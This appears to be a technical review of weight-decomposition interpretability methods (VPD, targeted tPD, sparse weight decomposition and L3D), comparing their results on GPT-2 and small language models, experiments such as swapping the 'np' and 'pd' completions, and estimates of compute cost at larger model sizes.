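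These figures weaken the case for VPD in the reconstruction comparison with standard transcoders. Some of the transcoders might have improved with more tokens, and training the smallest per-layer set on all 13.1 billion of them would have taken only about 3% of VPD's compute. The study does not include such a run, so its results do not separate the benefit of the method from the benefit of longer training.

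VPD's extra compute is easier to justify for results that transcoders do not provide, such as a decomposition of attention and a reconstruction made from the model's own weights. Standard transcoder training also has no counterpart to the combination test, which accounts for much of VPD's compute. Someone who only needs a sparse description of the MLPs could use transcoders, with about a hundredth of the compute or less, but the description would be less closely tied to the computation the model performs.

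## Decomposing only part of a model

Someone who wants to know how a language model handles one programming language, or where it stores one fact, doesn't need most of the 9,972 live subcomponents that VPD found. Decomposing the model only on chosen inputs, called the target data, avoids much of the compute needed for the rest. Christensen and Riggs did this in 2025 by running SPD on two sentences. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey published targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), which also trains on ordinary text to determine what the parts do on all other inputs.

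### Two sentences in GPT-2-small

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs first tested SPD on a toy transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. Its inputs are random tokens with a special token s inserted twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The model has to predict m, the token that followed the first s. This is a simple case of induction, in which a model continues a pattern from earlier in the text. In the first layer, m attends to the s before it and records that it follows an s. In the second layer, the final s attends to m and copies its identity.

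SPD could use up to 100 subcomponents in each of the six query, key and value matrices. It used one in each of five matrices and 11 in the second layer's value matrix, with about five of those 11 active at a time. Christensen and Riggs believe the value matrix needs more because it has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens. The masked model's predictions were almost perfect, with a KL divergence of 0.0001. Its first-layer attention patterns matched the original less well, with a divergence of 0.385. The loss covered only the prediction at the final token, so attention at positions that don't affect this prediction could probably change without affecting the loss.

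For this experiment, Christensen and Riggs put a small attention network in front of the causal importance networks to give them access to other tokens. SPD's original networks process one position at a time, so they may have to treat both uses of "bank" alike in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", although the second matters more for what follows. Adding the attention network slowed training from 12 steps per second to 10 on sequences of 64 tokens, and from 9 to 6 on sequences of 1,024.

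They then decomposed GPT-2-small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, on two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They went back to networks that take input from a single position, but gave each one the full list of activations entering the matrix. Training took 20,000 steps on a batch of only these two sentences, or roughly 300,000 tokens, compared with 13.1 billion in the main VPD run.

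With only two sentences of training data, SPD can build a new mechanism instead of finding the one the model uses. It can do this because most of the model's weights do nothing essential on those sentences and are free to be used for something else. For example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could output "golf" and "basketball" directly, and all the earlier causal importances could then fall to zero. On a large dataset, these subcomponents would cause errors on other texts.

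Christensen and Riggs discourage this with losses that mask a random subset of the layers and leave the others in their original form. A made-up mechanism then can't rely on its own layer's components being used, and it may be incompatible with the original weights in other layers. VPD's subset routing works similarly, but the GPT-2 run also kept SPD's layer-wise loss at a low weight, so it still needed the extra passes.

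The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first layer's MLP were active only on "obe" (the second token of "Kobe") and "Bryant", and one was active only on "Woods". Removing their directions from the original matrix sharply lowered the probability of the right sport but had little effect on 100 other factual sentences written by GPT-5. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit was specific to one direction of the association. Christensen and Riggs take this as evidence that some facts originate as early as the first MLP.

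It is unclear how much of GPT-2 this run covered. Bushnaq and colleagues say it decomposed a single layer, but Christensen and Riggs refer to "layers" and do not list the matrices decomposed. They report a 99% reduction in size, comparing the 96 subcomponents with the whole model. They also point out that an attention circuit with no active subcomponents still spreads attention evenly over the tokens.

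### What the parts do on other inputs

A rank-one piece responds only to the dot product of V with the incoming activations, so adding a vector orthogonal to all the target activations to V doesn't change the piece's output on the target data. The two sentences supply about 16 activation vectors per matrix, in a space of at least 768 dimensions, so they leave each V unconstrained in most directions.

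Vigouroux and Sharkey show the effect on the small superposition model with an identity matrix from the SPD paper. The model's first matrix compresses five inputs into two numbers, and its last matrix expands them back to five. When they ran SPD with only input 2 ever nonzero, SPD correctly recovered the first matrix's weights for input 2. That matrix's subcomponents had arbitrary weights for the other four inputs, because those inputs were always zero.

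Suppose the correct subcomponent for input 2 has V = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Another possible decomposition has two subcomponents with the same U:

- an important one, with V = (5, 1, −3, 0, 2);
- an unimportant one, with V = (−5, 0, 3, 0, −2).

They add up to the correct subcomponent, and the unimportant one does nothing when only input 2 is on, so SPD's losses are as low as for the correct answer. But deleting the important subcomponent to remove the network's handling of input 2 would also shift the result for input 1 by five times U. A search for damaging masks that used only the target data would also miss the problem.

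### Two streams of data

tPD trains on two streams. One contains the target data, and the other is a sample of the model's original training distribution, called non-target data. Each weight matrix W becomes

W′ = Σ_i m_i × U_i V_iᵀ + m_Δ × (W − Σ_i U_i V_iᵀ)

where m_i is the mask on subcomponent i and m_Δ is the mask on the delta component. Unlike VPD, tPD does not penalise the size of the delta components, which hold everything that the target data does not use.

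| | Target data | Non-target data |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponent masks | Adversarial and random, between g and 1 | Random, between g and 1 |
| Delta mask | Adversarial, between 0 and 1 | Always 1 |
| Weight on the importance minimality loss | 1 | 2 |

On target data, the search for damaging masks can remove any fraction of the delta components, so the subcomponents must reproduce the output without the rest of the weights.

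On non-target data, the delta components stay fully on. With m_Δ = 1, the formula simplifies to

W′ = W − Σ_i (1 − m_i) × U_i V_iᵀ

so the masked model is the original model with random amounts of the unimportant subcomponents taken out. Its output should not change. In the example above, the subcomponent with V = (5, 1, −3, 0, 2) now causes an error whenever input 1 is on, unless the causal importance network marks it as important there. Doing so raises the importance minimality loss, which applies to both streams. The cheapest solution is to bring the first entry of V back to zero.

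The same loss determines what goes into the delta components. A mechanism used only on non-target data would add to the loss as a subcomponent but adds nothing as part of a delta component, so training leaves it there. A mechanism used on both target and non-target data has to be a subcomponent, because the model can't rely on the delta components for target data. Vigouroux and Sharkey double the loss weight on non-target data because fewer subcomponents are active on it.

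Each training step runs one batch from each stream and sums the gradients before updating. The two batches were the same size in all the experiments. Vigouroux and Sharkey note that the ratio of batch sizes could be optimised, which might recover some of the compute that the second stream takes.

With input 2 of the five-input network as the target, tPD found one subcomponent in each matrix. Those in the first and last matrices resembled their counterparts in the full-data decomposition. In the identity matrix, tPD found only the slice that maps input 2's representation to itself. With inputs 1, 2 and 3 as targets, it recovered the whole identity matrix, because their representations span both dimensions.

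### Tests of speed and consistency

Vigouroux and Sharkey tested tPD on the compressed-computation network, with three of its 100 inputs as the target. tPD found exactly the three matching subcomponents in the matrix leading into the neurons. It converged in about 500 steps, while a decomposition on all the data with otherwise equal settings took about 2,500. Each tPD step processes two batches, so tPD used about 1,000 batches and the full decomposition about 2,500. tPD worked with as few as five slots per matrix, while the full decomposition needs at least 100.

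Nobody knows the true mechanisms of the 67-million-parameter language model, so the experiment on it tested whether tPD gives consistent results. The target data was two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different random seeds agreed closely, particularly in the V vectors, but agreed less in the U vectors of the query and key matrices. These two matrices can drift together during training, because attention depends only on how well their outputs match.

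They also decomposed the model on each prompt separately. Of the 77 subcomponents from the joint run, 18 had a strong match only in the "numpy" run, 19 only in the "pandas" run, and 32 in both. The remaining eight had no strong match in either.

### Extracting the CSS mechanisms

For a broader target, Vigouroux and Sharkey used all the CSS code in the Pile. CSS sets the appearance of web pages. They removed the comments so that the decomposition would not pick up mechanisms for ordinary English.

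| | CSS decomposition | VPD's full decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Slots | 6,584 | 38,912 |
| Live subcomponents | 1,638 | 9,972 |
| L0 | 89.6 | 205.0 |
| KL divergence under adversarial masks | 0.45 | 0.83 after 20 updates |

Vigouroux and Sharkey conclude that the CSS decomposition matches and exceeds the full one in accuracy. But the two divergences are hard to compare because one was measured on CSS and the other on the whole Pile. Vigouroux and Sharkey also don't say how many updates the search behind the 0.45 divergence used, and VPD's divergence ranges from 0.83 to 40 depending on that number. Evaluating VPD's decomposition on the same CSS files with the same search would show whether their conclusion is right.

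A model made of only the 1,638 subcomponents still predicts CSS fairly well, with a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original model. On every other language tested, the divergence was 2 or more. The reduced model mostly predicts "the" on English text and "count" on Python code.

Removing the model's CSS abilities while keeping the rest is harder than the reverse, because many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also active on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore looked for subcomponents that are often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One helps predict units such as "px" and "%" after a number. Another is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, which suggests it also encodes some information about the context. Subtracting such a subcomponent made the model worse at CSS and barely changed its performance on other languages.

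### Where the saving comes from

The table below breaks down the estimate that the CSS run took about 7% of the VPD run's compute. It starts from VPD and changes one setting at a time, using the same counting method as in the previous section. Changing the settings in a different order would shift some of the percentages but not the final figure.

| Change | Compute, relative to VPD |
|---|---|
| VPD's main run | 100% |
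| 6,584 slots instead of 38,912 | 61% |
| Causal importance network with two layers and half the width | 26% |
| Extra loss with all subcomponents on; adversarial loss only in the last 80% of training | 28% |
| 50,000 steps instead of 400,000 | 3.5% |
| Second data stream of equal size | 7.0% |

The smaller causal importance network has about 52 million weights, compared with 539 million in VPD. It saves about as much compute as the reduction in slots does. The conversion into next-token scores now takes 64% of the compute in each masked pass, so reducing the slots further would save little on this model.

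The largest saving comes from the shorter run, but it is unclear how much of that saving is due to the narrower target. The toy model converged faster, but nobody has tried a full decomposition of the language model in 50,000 steps. If 100,000 steps were enough for VPD, the CSS run would take 28% of its compute instead of 7%.

The estimate also depends on which operations are counted. It leaves out the multiplications by the delta components, which matter more here because the subcomponents are so much smaller. Including them in both runs raises the figure to about 9%. The published count includes adversarial passes for both streams, but the description of the method has only random masks on non-target data. Leaving out the adversarial passes and the extra loss on non-target data gives a figure of about 5%.

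The CSS run took about 30% of the compute used to pretrain the model, or under five hours on an H100 at 40% of its peak speed. Memory use falls even more because the run trained about 70 million numbers instead of 660 million, and all the texts in a batch share their adversarial sources. Even with separate sources at each token position, there are about 3.4 million sources instead of 1.28 billion.

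### Editing a 12-layer model

Vigouroux and Sharkey then applied the "numpy" and "pandas" prompts to a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embedding table, three times as many as VPD decomposed. If the model has the same vocabulary as the four-layer one, the run took between 4 × 10^17 and 9 × 10^17 FLOPs, depending on whether one counts the delta components, or less than 1% of the compute of the main VPD run. The prompts are three tokens long and the non-target texts are 64, so the run processed only about 260 million tokens.

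tPD found 248 subcomponents. Some affected only the "np" completion, some only "pd", and some both. Subtracting the ones specific to a prompt erased that completion. On general text the effect was tiny, with a KL divergence below 0.01.

They also rewired the model in layer 9, using two pairs of subcomponents that were highly specific to the two prompts, one pair in the value matrix and one in the MLP's narrowing matrix. They swapped the U vectors within each pair and kept the V vectors, so that each subcomponent responded to its usual input but wrote the other one's output. They also rescaled the swapped vectors, because the two subcomponents respond with different strengths. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside ordinary code. On most other tokens the divergence stayed below 0.1. They tried only these two pairs, so the result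 was not selected from many attempts.

The swap is good evidence that the subcomponents reflect how the model works, because the training losses don't reward it. However, both completions are short memorised sequences, which Vigouroux and Sharkey consider a relatively easy case. They expect removing knowledge about the world to take more work, both in choosing the target data and in designing the edit.

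For comparison, they decomposed the same model on the two prompts alone, without delta components or non-target data. The subcomponents reproduced the two completions correctly, but subtracting any of them heavily damaged the model's output on other text. One would expect this if most of each V vector is arbitrary.

Christensen and Riggs also trained on isolated sentences, but their edits had few side effects. Two differences may explain this. They removed only the part of the original matrix that lay along a subcomponent's directions, rather than subtracting the subcomponent itself. They also checked for side effects on 100 short factual sentences, while Vigouroux and Sharkey used more than 100,000 tokens of general text and looked at the worst 1% of them.

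### What a partial decomposition misses

On the two import prompts, tPD found 77 subcomponents in the four-layer model, while the same prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents in VPD's full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute the difference mainly to merging. If two subcomponents in one matrix are always active together on the target data, with their inner activations in a constant ratio, a single rank-one subcomponent can replace both.

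With such short prompts, merging is almost unavoidable. The two prompts contain six tokens, but "import" has the same activations in both because they don't depend on the tokens that follow. Each matrix therefore receives only five different activation vectors, and five rank-one pieces are enough to reproduce its outputs for them. This means that 24 matrices need at most 120 pieces, however many mechanisms the model uses, and the 72 matrices of a 12-layer model need at most 360. The counts of 77 and 248 thus reflect the prompts more than the number of mechanisms.

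Merged subcomponents can still be useful for editing, as the swap shows. They are less useful for explaining how the model produces a completion, since one of them may combine dozens of separate steps. More varied target data would split them, but would also bring in mechanisms irrelevant to the question. The researcher has to choose data that separates the mechanisms of interest and activates little else, without knowing in advance what those mechanisms are.

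Another problem is that some networks carry out the same task in two ways, either of which is sufficient. The importance minimality loss then favours keeping one mechanism and leaving the other in the delta component. The search for damaging masks can't detect this, because the output stays the same whether the delta component is on or off. Full decompositions have the same weakness, but in them the second mechanism may show up as a subcomponent on other inputs. Someone trying to delete dangerous knowledge from a model could therefore remove the mechanism that the decomposition found and leave the other one working.

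Vigouroux and Sharkey tested for hidden copies by removing each subcomponent twice, once from the full model and once from a model containing only the active subcomponents. If removal does little harm to the full model but clearly harms the reduced one, something in the discarded weights is probably compensating. To check the test, they built a small network with two attention layers that each learned the same copying task. tPD missed many of the attention subcomponents, and the test detected this. In the 12-layer model, they found no sign of hidden copies for the import prompts, but some preliminary evidence of them in the CSS decomposition. The test is conclusive for only a small fraction of subcomponents, so there could be more hidden copies.

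Combining partial decompositions also doesn't give a full one for much less compute. At 7% each, about 14 targets as broad as CSS would take as much compute as the VPD run. Each run would rediscover the mechanisms its target shares with the others, possibly merged differently, and someone would have to reconcile the results. But for a single well-defined question about a model, tPD takes far less compute than a full decomposition, provided the target data covers the relevant behaviour.

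## Other ways to decompose weights and what they cost

Targeted decomposition reduces the work but still trains by running the model with parts switched off. Sparse weight decomposition (SWD) and Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) fit their parts without doing this. SWD factorises weight matrices one at a time, and L3D looks for patterns in the gradients of the unmodified model. Neither trains for the combination test, so it is an open question whether that test is worth the compute.

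### Splitting a matrix into two sparse ones

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two matrices, A and B, whose entries are mostly zero. Column i of A and row i of B form one unit. Like a subcomponent, a unit is a rank-one piece of the matrix, but it reads from only some of the incoming activations and writes to only some of the outgoing ones.

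In SWD, the number of units equals the smaller dimension of the matrix. A 3,072 × 768 matrix gets 768 units, whereas VPD used 3,584 slots for a matrix of that shape. If the matrix holds more than 768 mechanisms in superposition, SWD cannot give each its own unit.

SWD chooses A and B to minimise

the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over activations h, with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together.

At a sparsity of 0.5, K is half the number of weights in W. The loss compares only the outputs of this one matrix, so computing it doesn't require running the later layers. It depends on the data only through G, the average of hᵀh, which can be computed with a single forward pass over some sample text. G determines how much each error in the weights adds to the loss. If one incoming activation is typically ten times as large as another, the same error in its weights adds a hundred times as much.

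Finding the best places for the zeros is computationally infeasible, so SWD uses a network-compression heuristic from *Two Sparse Matrices Are Better than One* (Boža and Macko, 2024). The heuristic holds B fixed, solves a least-squares problem for A, keeps the largest-magnitude entries, and sets the rest to zero. It carries a correction for the resulting error into the next attempt. After five attempts, it holds A fixed and does the same for B. For GPT-2 Small, Yan and colleagues ran 40 of these rounds, then 20 updates that refit one factor without moving the zeros.

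The SWD paper reports tokens rather than FLOPs, but its settings allow a rough estimate. If each of the 420 or so updates takes a few matrix multiplications, the solver uses on the order of 10^13 FLOPs for a 3,072 × 768 matrix. Collecting activations from 16,384 tokens adds about 3 × 10^12 FLOPs. One training step of the main VPD run took 2.4 × 10^14 FLOPs, so SWD can factorise this matrix with less compute than one VPD step.

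The variant that uses no data replaces G with the identity matrix, so it treats all weight errors alike. At a sparsity of 0.75, the difference between W and AB was 37% as large as W, compared with 42% for the version that used activations. The version with activations still predicted text better at high sparsity, because its errors were in directions that the model's activations rarely take.

### How much of each model SWD replaced

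In Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter language model, Yan and colleagues decomposed and replaced only one weight matrix, the MLP down-projection in layer 31. They also replaced a single matrix in each of three smaller Qwen2.5 models.

The table shows how many tokens each method used and how much the model's cross-entropy loss then rose. SWD's sparsity is 0.5 throughout, and the transcoder rows give results for whichever of two widths had the lower loss.

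| Model and layer | Method | Tokens | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | SWD | 16,384 | 0.0009 |
| | Transcoder | 2.0 million | 0.0005 |
| | Modified VPD | 4.2 million | 0.0009 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 18 | SWD | 2,048 | 0.0007 |
| | Transcoder | 25.2 million | 0.0012 |
| | Modified VPD | 16.8 million | 0.0009 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, layer 31 | SWD | 2,048 | −0.0004 |
| | Transcoder | 134.2 million | 0.0004 |
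| | Modified VPD | 200.0 million | 0.0018 |

The modified VPD is a much weaker method than the published one. It trains the masked matrix to reproduce its own local output, using the causal importances as masks, although VPD's inventors had deliberately avoided training on fixed masks like these. Yan and colleagues also trained a version that kept VPD's comparison of final outputs, but on GPT-2 its loss never came close enough to the original model's, even after 1.6 billion tokens, and they left it out of the later tests. The results are therefore weak evidence of how SWD's units compare with those of a well-trained VPD decomposition.

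Replacing every matrix is harder because the errors accumulate. Yan and colleagues did this only for GPT-2 Small. They factorised all 48 attention and MLP matrices using 4.2 million tokens, which gave a loss of 3.90. Training the nonzero entries on next-token prediction for another 16.4 million tokens lowered the loss to 3.44. A GPT-2-sized model trained from scratch with equally sparse weights had a loss of 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens.

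By the counting rule, the factorisation and fine-tuning together took about 2 × 10^16 FLOPs. This is about 0.02% of the compute for the main VPD run, even though GPT-2 has three times as many decomposed weights. But the fine-tuning rewarded better text prediction instead of agreement with the original GPT-2. The learning rate was so low that few entries can have changed by much more than 0.0005, yet these small changes improved the loss considerably.

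### Sufficiency and necessity

After factorising a matrix, Yan and colleagues look for the units that matter for a particular task. One task is to complete a year range with a later year, and another is to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. They score each unit by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the task margin, which is the average score of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones. They then test the top k units in two ways:

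- Sufficiency: keep these units, fix all the others at their average activation, and divide the new margin by the old one.
- Necessity: fix these units at their average activation, leave the others alone, and measure how far the margin falls.

If the margin is 4 with all units active and 3.8 with only the top 20, those 20 have a sufficiency of 0.95.

The main measure of size is the number of nonzero weights in the selected units. In the single-matrix tests, SWD generally needed fewer nonzero weights than transcoders or the modified VPD to reach the same scores. The result on GPT-2 also held when Yan and colleagues set the unselected units to zero instead of to their averages. With those units at zero, SWD at a sparsity of 0.75 needed 12,303 nonzero weights to keep the full margin on the year task, and the narrower transcoder needed 184,320.

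Much of this 15-fold difference follows from the design. A transcoder unit for this matrix has 3,840 weights, while an SWD unit at that sparsity averages 768. From these sizes, the transcoder circuit had 48 units and the SWD circuit probably had about 16. Sparser units therefore account for a factor of about five, and fewer units for about three. The SWD replacement was also slightly less accurate here, with a rise in loss of 0.008.

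SWD's advantage was less consistent when both methods replaced a whole MLP, as transcoders normally do. SWD often needed fewer nonzero weights to reach the same necessity score, but the transcoder did about as well in several sufficiency tests and comparisons of unit counts.

High sufficiency is also easier to reach when only one matrix changes. With the version that used no data, three units had a sufficiency of 0.96 on a task about completing Python documentation. The other 47 matrices were running normally, so the three units could account for most of the matrix's effect on the task, or the task could hardly depend on this matrix. Reporting the score with no units selected would distinguish the two.

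### Decomposing gradients

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) starts from the idea that changing a weight the model does not use on an input should not change the output on that input. The paper's method, L3D, therefore looks for directions in weight space, called subnetworks, such that a few of them explain how the output on any one input responds to small weight changes.

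In each training step, L3D pairs every input in a batch with another input chosen at random. It measures the distance between the model's outputs on the two inputs and computes the gradient g of this distance with respect to the weights, treating the second output as fixed. Chrisman and colleagues considered comparing with a uniform or average output instead, but thought a real output would be less biased and more typical of what the model produces.

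L3D then multiplies g by a learned matrix V_in, which gives one number per subnetwork. It keeps the largest 10% of these numbers across the batch, sets the rest to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix, V_out, to rebuild the gradient. The loss is

L = ‖g − V_out × top(V_in × g)‖ / ‖g‖

and training adjusts V_in and V_out. The columns of V_out are the subnetworks. L3D stores them in low-rank form to save memory.

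L3D runs the target model forward and backward once per step, with its original weights. The distance between two outputs is a single number, so L3D does not need APD's separate backward pass for every output. It mainly needs more memory, because it uses a separate weight gradient for each input, while an ordinary backward pass sums the gradients over the batch. For the 28 million weights that VPD decomposed, one gradient for each of 64 texts would take about 7 GB. One for every token position in those texts would take 3.7 TB if stored in full. Projecting the gradients onto the subnetworks adds compute that grows with the number of subnetworks.

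L3D worked well on small networks with known mechanisms. In one with ten inputs and five hidden dimensions, it found a subnetwork for each input, and the coefficients derived from them closely matched the true ones (r² = 0.92). On a network that squares five inputs, the error in rebuilding the gradients was 32%. With only five subnetworks, the 10% limit allowed an average of half a subnetwork per input, so the fixed k caused problems, as it had in APD.

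The largest language model Chrisman and colleagues tried was TinyStories-8M, and they decomposed only one of its attention blocks, which has about 250,000 weights. They used 100 subnetworks and made 100 passes through 10,000 texts of 16 tokens each. The reconstruction error was 40%, but many subnetworks still had a recognisable role, such as predicting "a" after "Once upon". The researchers describe these results as mainly qualitative and obtained with minimal compute and little tuning.

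### Which aims the methods enforce

| Aim | SWD | L3D |
|---|---|---|
| Parts sum to the original weights | Approximately, with the remainder discarded | No |
| Few parts needed per input | No, it selects units for a whole task after fitting | Yes, by limiting how many rebuild the gradients |
| Unneeded parts removable in any combination | No | No |
| Simple parts | Yes, rank one with few nonzero weights | Partly, through a limit on rank |
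| Tested under adversarial ablation | No | No |

L3D's subnetworks cannot sum to the weights because they have a fixed length and an arbitrary sign. They show which way to move the weights to affect certain outputs, but not how much of the existing weights belongs to each mechanism. The closest Chrisman and colleagues came to testing subnetworks in combination was moving the squaring network's weights along two of them at once. Each subnetwork's effect was mostly limited to its own outputs.

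L3D also assumes that the effects of small weight changes predict the effects of large ones. Chrisman and colleagues doubt that this holds for every circuit. Their only language model result comes from an attention block, and such estimates are known to fail in attention.

### Whether ablation training is worth its compute

The methods that need less compute are easiest to justify when someone has a specific task and can check the result directly. A researcher who wants to remove a behaviour can factorise a matrix in seconds, edit a unit, and test the edited model on other text. It matters little whether the decomposition would hold up under billions of other ablations if nobody performs them. This fits the practical standard of robustness that Bushnaq and colleagues suggest. They add that a failure may do limited harm if it affects only a few inputs.

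VPD's own results also weaken the case for the compute-heavy test. Its decomposition fails under long searches for damaging masks, even though training against such masks used a lot of compute. SWD needs little compute, so it is practical to repeat a factorisation with different data or sparsity and keep only the findings that recur.

But the sufficiency and necessity tests are weak evidence that the units are the model's own mechanisms, because arbitrary units can sometimes pass them easily. Yan and colleagues ran the same tests on factorisations built from random orthogonal matrices, which reproduce W exactly but whose units are arbitrary. SWD usually needed fewer units than these factorisations and always used fewer weights per unit. On the task about people in a sentence, though, the number of random units needed was competitive with SWD's.

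With 768 units in a fixed ranking, these tests also cover at most 768 sets to keep and 768 to remove, out of 2^768 possible combinations. The tests always switch a unit's variation off completely. Bushnaq and colleagues object to earlier methods that learn a mask and then use that same mask as the ablation. Their objection, which applies equally to SWD, is that a part that is truly unnecessary should also be removable by half.

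Combinations matter because units can affect one another. Yan and colleagues found moderate interactions in GPT-2's layer 8 between many pairs of units that feed into the MLP's nonlinear function, so the effect of removing two units together is not the sum of their separate effects. They caution against treating every unit as independent and describe the circuits as specific to the task and the test.

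Even for editing, a decomposition needs to improve on simpler methods. One SWD unit helped raise the score of "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is", with very small effects on seven unrelated prompts. A rank-one edit made directly from the prompt's activations, without a decomposition, gave a better trade-off between the intended change and the side effects.

SWD is therefore a reasonable way to find candidates for an edit that someone will test anyway. The evidence does not support using its units to explain a whole network, or to argue that a model has no other mechanism for the same behaviour. Those uses need something like the combination test, and even VPD has passed only a weak form of it.

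An experiment that takes little compute could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could factorise the 67-million-parameter model with SWD, select units for a task, and search for damaging masks on the remaining units. They could then run the same search on the VPD decomposition, with the same prompts and a similar number of active weights, to measure how much robustness the ablation training adds.

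## How the cost grows with model size and what could reduce it

Ablation training has to work on much larger models than it does today to be useful for most purposes. The table compares the methods that use it, each on the largest network in its main published results. The first three rows are full-data decompositions, while tPD decomposed its 12-layer model on only two prompts.

| Method | Largest model | What the run trains | Passes per step | Length of run | Main bottleneck |
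|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APD | Two-layer toy network, 100,000 weights | 20 million numbers in 200 full-size components | 2 forward, 101 backward | 10,000 steps | One backward pass per output; size of components |
| SPD | Three-layer toy network, 100,000 weights | 3 million numbers in subcomponents, plus tiny importance networks | 8 forward, 7 backward | 200,000 steps | One masked pass per matrix |
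| VPD | Four-layer language model, 28 million weights | 121 million numbers in subcomponents, 539 million in the importance network | 6 forward, 5 backward | 400,000 steps, 13.1 billion tokens | Importance network; search for damaging masks |
| tPD | 12-layer language model, 85 million weights | About 60 million numbers in total | 9 forward, 7 backward | 30,000 steps, 260 million tokens | Merged mechanisms on narrow data |

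The tPD count covers both data streams and assumes three mask updates per step, as in VPD.

Each full-data method removed the main bottleneck of the one before. SPD avoids APD's backward pass for each output, but on a model with 192 matrices its layer-wise loss would still take as much compute per token as about 2,500 forward passes through the target model. VPD's subset routing makes the number of passes independent of the number of matrices. Larger models still need more compute per pass and probably longer runs.

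According to Vigouroux and Sharkey, no full-data decomposition larger than VPD's existed by July 2026. SPD's inventors had earlier tried larger models, with a few billion parameters, Lee Sharkey said in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. They then moved to models with millions of parameters to get some early traction before scaling back up.

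### The cost per token

For a method built like VPD, the compute for one token is

T + 3 × I + 3 × (1 + n) × M

where T is a forward pass through the target model, I is one through the causal importance network, M is one through the masked model, and n is the number of mask updates per training step. Each factor of 3 covers a forward pass and a backward pass that takes twice as much compute. The 1 in the brackets is the pass with random masks.

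Without the next-token scores and the attention operation, the compute for a pass depends only on the number of weights. For every weight it decomposed, the VPD run had 19.0 weights in the importance network and 4.28 numbers in the subcomponents. With three mask updates, the formula gives

1 + 3 × 19.0 + 3 × 4 × 4.28 ≈ 109 target forward passes.

Decomposition takes about 36 times as much compute per token as ordinary training, which takes the equivalent of three forward passes. The importance network accounts for 52% of decomposition's compute, the search for damaging masks for 35%, and the pass with random masks for 12%.

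The real run took the equivalent of only 53 target passes per token. Next-token scores and attention account for about 60% of the compute in a forward pass through that small model, and decomposition increases that part much less than the rest. In a model with billions of weights and the same vocabulary and text length, their share would be about 5%, so 109 passes per token is the better estimate for a model that size.

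### A model with 6.4 billion weights

A transformer with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and the same six matrices per layer as VPD's target model would have 32 × 12 × 4,096² ≈ 6.4 billion weights in those matrices. Decomposing it with VPD's proportions would require 1.66 million subcomponent slots and an importance network of about 120 billion weights. Each token would take 1.4 × 10^12 FLOPs.

The total depends on how many tokens the run needs. The table gives three possibilities, assuming the target model was trained on 2 trillion tokens. As before, the GPUs are H100s that run at 40% of their peak speed and cost $3 per hour.

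| Assumption | Tokens | FLOPs | GPU-hours | Rental cost | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of tokens as VPD | 13.1 billion | 1.8 × 10^22 | 13,000 | $39,000 | 0.24 times |
| A quarter of the pretraining data, as in VPD | 500 billion | 7 × 10^23 | 490,000 | $1.5 million | 9 times |
| Same number of tokens per weight as VPD | 3 trillion | 4.2 × 10^24 | 2.9 million | $8.8 million | 54 times |

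These figures are calculated from stated assumptions. Nobody has measured a scaling law for parameter decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues have published full decompositions of only two language models, which they trained on different kinds of text.

The first row probably underestimates the cost, because a larger model is likely to have more mechanisms that it rarely uses. VPD's threshold for counting a subcomponent as alive is an average importance of one in a million, which over the whole run is equivalent to being fully needed at about 13,000 positions. A subcomponent needed once in 100 million tokens would come up only about 130 times, which may be too few to learn it properly. The third row may overestimate the cost, because every text trains many subcomponents at once.

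An estimate that keeps VPD's proportions may also be too low. In the VPD run, the importance network compressed its input from 27,648 numbers to 2,048, a ratio of 13.5. For the 32-layer model, it would have to compress 1.2 million numbers to about 10,900, a ratio of 108. Bushnaq and colleagues made their importance network wider than the target model so that it could hold the activations of all layers. Keeping the ratio at 13.5 would require a network eight times as wide, with about 6 trillion weights.

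According to the VPD training recipe, deeper models may also need more mask updates. If the number of updates grew in proportion to depth, the 32-layer model would need 24 per step instead of three, and the compute per token would rise from 109 target passes to about 380.

Running the target model is relatively easy, even when the model is very large. Goodfire collected 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model with a trillion parameters, in one overnight run. For VPD, such a run would account for only the first term of the formula, which is less than 1% of the total compute.

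### What each remedy could save

The next table shows the effect of some possible changes, made one at a time, with everything else kept in proportion to the VPD run. The unit is again a forward pass through the target model.

| Change | Term it reduces | Passes per token | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 109 | VPD's main run |
| Importance network half as deep as the target model, instead of twice | I | 78 | tPD on CSS code |
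| Importance network with one small hidden layer | I | 56 | tPD on two prompts |
| Search for damaging masks only in the last fifth of training | n | 79 | tPD on two prompts, four-layer model |
| Half the slots | M and I | 80 | VPD, four-layer model |
| Original matrices wherever no mask applies | M | 90 | Not part of the published VPD method |

Combining the half-depth importance network with the last three changes would cut the figure almost fourfold, to about 29. Using the small hidden layer instead of the half-depth network would cut it tenfold, to about 11. Only the reduction in slots has passed a test in a full decomposition of a language model, and nobody has tested the changes together.

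#### The importance network

Eliminating the importance network's compute entirely would only halve the total. The small importance network in the table has a hidden layer two thirds as wide as the target model, the same ratio that Vigouroux and Sharkey used (512 units for a model of width 768). For VPD's target model and slots, it would have 34 million weights instead of 539 million.

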